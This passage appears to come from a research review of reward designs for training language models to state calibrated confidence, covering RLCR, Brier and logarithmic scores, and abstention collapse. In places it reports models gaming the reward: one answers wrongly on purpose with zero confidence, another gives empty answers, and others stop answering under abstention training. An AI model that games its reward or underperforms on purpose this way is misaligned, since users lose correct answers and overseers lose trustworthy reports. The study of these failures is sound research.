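Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used this derivation after their first method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, had failed. That method scored each rollout at only one threshold, whereas a stated confidence lets the reward cover all of them at once. Their scores were 1, 2*t* − 1 and −1, which are twice as far apart as those above, so the average doubles to 2*pc* − *c*². For a single answer, the reward is 2*c* − *c*² if it is right and −*c*² if it is wrong:

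| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

A confidence of 0 therefore gets the same reward as an abstention under (1, 0, −1), and a confidence of 1 gets the same reward as a plain answer.

### Why the Brier score needs a point for being right

Used alone, the Brier score has a serious flaw, because it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. A model that is right 30% of the time and truthfully states 30% confidence averages 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence gets 1 every time. Below 50% accuracy, a truthful model's average also falls as it improves. Going from 30% to 40% accuracy lowers it from 0.79 to 0.76.

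Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they continued training a model they had already trained to answer questions, now with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds 1 point for a correct answer. On the scale used above, the truthful model now averages 0.79 + 0.3 = 1.09, while the deliberately wrong one still gets 1. In general, the average for a truthful model is 1 + *p*², which rises with accuracy. Leaving out the constant 1, the RLCR reward is

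correct − (*c* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. This is the same reward as that of Wu and colleagues, so averaging over thresholds supplies the point for correctness automatically. At any single threshold, a model with a better chance of being right never earns less, and that remains true of the average.

The same remedy does not work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score rewards a right answer with log *c* and a wrong one with log(1 − *c*), so its penalties have no limit. With 1 point added for correctness, a truthful model has to be right about 65% of the time before it earns more than a deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues tested this on a small guessing game in which the model could either predict which of five possible draws would come next or give an invalid answer. The model gave the invalid answer nearly every time with the logarithmic score, but predicted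 34.4% of draws correctly with the Brier score. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version caused no such collapse and lost only 2.6 percentage points of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which they derived by giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. They kept it bounded by cutting off the most extreme confidences. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, for example, the reward is equivalent to the logarithmic score plus about 4.6 points for a correct answer, which is just enough to keep the model from gaining reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

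### Should correctness count for more than one point?

Che and colleagues argue that it should. If a correct answer earns α extra points, it scores α − 1 + 2*c* more than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence *c*. At α = 1, the gap is 2*c*. A model that states 2% confidence on a hard question then gains only 0.04 points by getting it right, and one that states 0% gains nothing, so it could keep answering wrongly and accurately reporting that it has no confidence. At α = 2, a correct answer scores at least one point more than a wrong one.

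Damani and colleagues prove that a weight of 1 is enough to make the best policy both accurate and truthful. This is consistent with the argument for a larger weight, which concerns how strongly training pushes a poor policy towards the best one. RLCR kept its accuracy at a weight of 1, so the larger weight looks like a precaution. It does not change which confidence earns the most, because the extra points do not depend on *c*, but it makes calibration a smaller part of the total reward, which could slow the learning of accurate confidence.

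In simulations by Che and colleagues, models trained with the full Brier score did at least as well as models trained with a version that stayed constant below the deployment threshold, even when only that threshold would be used. Under the constant version, a confidence of 0.1 earned the same reward as one of 0.6 for the same answer, and the learned confidence drifted to the threshold.

### RLCR on factual questions and mathematics

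In RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty and without dividing advantages by the standard deviation. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions.

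In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

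| Training | HotpotQA: correct | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: correct | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Three-value, (1, 0.5, 0) | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
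| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The binary-reward model output a confidence of 0.9 or more almost every time, whether its answer was right or wrong. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first one's answers, did almost as well on HotpotQA but generalized less well to other questions.

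A model can have a calibration error as low as 0.03 and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% for every answer would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence could not separate them at all. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence roughly three times in ten. On CommonsenseQA, the binary-reward model appeared well calibrated only because it was right about 90% of the time and always stated a confidence close to that.

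In mathematics, RLCR got 72.7% right, compared with 72.9% for the binary reward, and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched that error and had a better AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. Short supervised training on 500 written analyses raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 too, but accuracy on non-mathematical questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer to these questions but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

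Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its outputs shrank from 249 to 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the binary-reward model to write the same kind of analysis left its error at 0.34.

The gain also varies between models. For Qwen3 8B, RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, with an AUROC of 0.58, a much weaker result than for the older Qwen2.5. On the other question sets, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.17. This drop was also smaller than Qwen2.5's, but the final error was lower.

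### Is it better than a three-value reward?

In the table's direct comparison, RLCR is clearly better calibrated than the three-value model, with equal accuracy on HotpotQA. But the test favours RLCR, because the three-value model had learned to abstain rather than state a numerical confidence, and the test prompt did not allow it to abstain.

Damani and colleagues explain the result by noting that an abstention reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. They add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so stop improving. Both points are reasonable, and the second is consistent with the abstention trap that Gao and colleagues found.

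A fairer test would let the three-value model abstain, hide RLCR's answers below a confidence of 0.5, and compare the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers. If the three-value model did better at its own threshold, a developer who needs only that threshold might still prefer it.

### Smaller models that rank their own answers well

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They used PPO, which trains an additional network alongside the model. This network's prediction at the end of an answer estimates whether the answer is right, which provides a second source of confidence without extra text.

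| Model | Correct | AUROC | Calibration error | Right decision at *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 33.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 38.8% |
| Stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 78.2% |
| PPO's extra network | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 71.8% |

A decision is right if it shows a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. The binary-reward model made the right decision on 38.8% of problems, only slightly above its accuracy, because its stated confidence was rarely low enough for an answer to be withheld. Training the confidence doubled the share of right decisions without reducing accuracy.

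On this test, the small model from Wu and colleagues is better than GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as they emphasise. A user would still be better off with GPT-5, which earns an average RLCR reward (accuracy minus the Brier score) of 0.47 per problem, compared with 0.23 for the small model and 0 for a model that always states zero confidence. GPT-5 was also not trained for this reward, only asked to state its confidence.

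They also report that the skill carries over to SimpleQA's factual questions, although training used only mathematics. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model was poorly calibrated. It got 5.8% of the questions right, and its calibration error of 0.46 suggests that it typically stated a confidence of about 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, it made the right decision on 54.0% of the questions. Even if it withheld all its correct answers, it must have shown wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. Its average reward was −0.28, better than the untrained model's −0.70 but worse than the 0 it would have received by declining every question.

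So the model learned to rank unfamiliar questions somewhat better, but it didn't learn where to place the threshold. A developer can adjust the threshold afterwards by checking how often answers at each stated confidence are right on a few hundred labelled questions from the new subject, but the ranking is harder to repair.

Wu and colleagues extended the method to individual solution steps, so that an application could highlight one doubtful step instead of hiding the whole answer. The training data had labels only for final answers, so they combined the step confidences into one number and applied the same reward to it. Multiplying the confidences worked poorly for individual steps, because a model can state 80% for every step of a wrong ten-step solution and still get a sensible product of about 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead forces the model to give at least one step a low value,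 ideally the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging each step, the minimum raised the AUROC for steps from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product.

Good calibration also doesn't help a model choose between its own answers to the same question. If it produces one right and one wrong answer and states 50% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to pick the right one.

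### A direct test where abstention training collapsed

Che and colleagues proposed stated confidence to fix the collapse they had analysed. The model cannot abstain during training, so it cannot learn to abstain on everything. The update to its confidence is proportional to *p* − *c*, the probability that its answer is correct minus its stated confidence, and does not shrink when the confidence is low. In a model that can abstain, the update shrinks as the model stops answering.

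In simulations with an error penalty of 4.5 and a strong internal signal of difficulty, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. A model trained with abstention ended up answering none, while a model trained to state its confidence answered 44% and earned 97% of the available points.

They then used the same mixture of easy and hard questions on which Qwen2.5 1.5B had stopped answering, with a correctness weight of 2. Across three runs, coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8 and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98 and accuracy of 94%.

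The direction of the change is convincing because the same questions and algorithm had produced a collapse under the three-value reward. The smaller model's confidence is less impressive. Its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22, while stating 50% for every answer would score 0.25. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.05. Che and colleagues attribute the smaller model's weakness to how they read out its confidence. At the start, this readout passed only 47% of a group of questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

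Abstention training might not have collapsed on an easier mixture, where a model gains points by answering every question, and the advantage of a stated confidence would be smaller there.

### Confidence read from a probe

That readout is the main gap between the theory and a usable product. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, computed the confidence from the model's state after the question. The model did not write the confidence itself, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test written confidence.

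A confidence score computed before the answer can reflect how hard the question is, but not whether this particular attempt went wrong. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested probes on Gemma 4 31B with multiple-choice factual questions. A probe at the end of the question predicted correctness barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53, while a probe immediately after the answer reached 0.66.

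Second, a probe always produces a number, while a written confidence is sampled. If a model writes "0.95" nearly every time, the rollouts contain few other values for training to reinforce, much as with a model that never abstains. This could explain one of the weaker results of Damani and colleagues. When they trained only the analysis and confidence of the overconfident binary-reward model, its calibration error fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was just 0.53. They suspect that the earlier training had left the model's outputs with too little variety.

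The reply to the objection is that RLCR and the method of Wu and colleagues both trained written confidence, which improved a great deal in experiments. The proofs about the probe don't cover those systems.

### Does a stated confidence measure correctness at all?

Kumaran objects that a model's stated confidence may mostly reflect its readiness to commit to an answer rather than whether the answer is right. If so, applying a threshold to it would reproduce the model's existing pattern of abstaining and add little information.

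Kumaran tested how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will abstain and whether its answer is correct. Each of eight existing models, four of them reasoning models, answered a question and then stated its confidence in a separate step, without knowing that it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

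This gap alone proves little. If a perfectly calibrated model abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.5, its confidence would perfectly predict whether it abstained, but not whether it was correct, because answers given with 60% confidence would still be wrong 40% of the time.

Kumaran therefore used a second measure, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. In the four models without written reasoning, this probability predicted correctness better than the stated confidence did. The part of the stated confidence that it could not explain still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. This is much stronger evidence that stated confidence contains something unrelated to correctness.

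Activations in Gemma 4 supported the same conclusion. A probe applied just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Changing the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. The gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations, but the option probability is a poor measure for these models because their written reasoning resolves most of the uncertainty before the answer. In four of seven comparisons, the stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probability did. Kumaran also stresses that stated confidence carries some information about correctness throughout.

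The best reply is that the experiment used existing models without training them to match their confidence to their results. Training with a proper scoring rule does this. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.50 to 0.69, and on the competition problems of Wu and colleagues the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. These gains show that training can change the habit, but the part unrelated to correctness may remain, and it could still be large on HotpotQA, where the AUROC is modest. Kumaran suggests that training may have to change the internal state behind both the confidence and the choice, not just the wording. Repeating the two-stage experiment on a model before and after RLCR would test this directly.

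### Grading errors and plain refusals

A proper scoring rule trains the model to state its chance of being marked right, which equals its chance of being right only if the grader makes no mistakes. For example, an answer with a 40% chance of being right has a 56% chance of passing Yue and Vance's lenient Qwen judge. A well-trained model would state 0.56, and an application with a threshold of 0.5 would show the answer even though it is probably wrong. For this reason, Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check.

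This kind of error is easier to correct when the model states a confidence than when it abstains. The developer can compare the stated confidences with a carefully graded sample and move the threshold without retraining the model. This does not help with a wrong answer that the judge always accepts, because the model learns to state high confidence in it.

Another objection is that users may need a plain refusal. Someone who asks about a drug dose may not know what to do with "confidence: 0.4" and may just read the dose. The application can show "I don't know" instead of the answer when the confidence falls below a threshold. But somebody has to choose that threshold, and users lose the protection if another developer runs the same model without one, whereas a model trained to abstain does so in any application.

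Hiding answers also wastes computation, because the model has to finish every attempt before it can state its confidence in the result. The method of Davidov and colleagues can abandon a hopeless attempt partway through. For an agent that takes actions during an attempt, a confidence stated at the end may come too late. If the agent has already deleted a file, for example, withholding its final message won't restore the file. Such an agent needs to state its confidence before each risky action.

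The separation is convenient, however, for questions whose correct answer may be "Unknown". The model can answer "Unknown" and state 0.9 when it is fairly sure that the premises don't settle the question, or answer "True" and state 0.4 when it couldn't work the problem out. A three-value reward requires two different phrases for these two cases and a grader that never confuses them.
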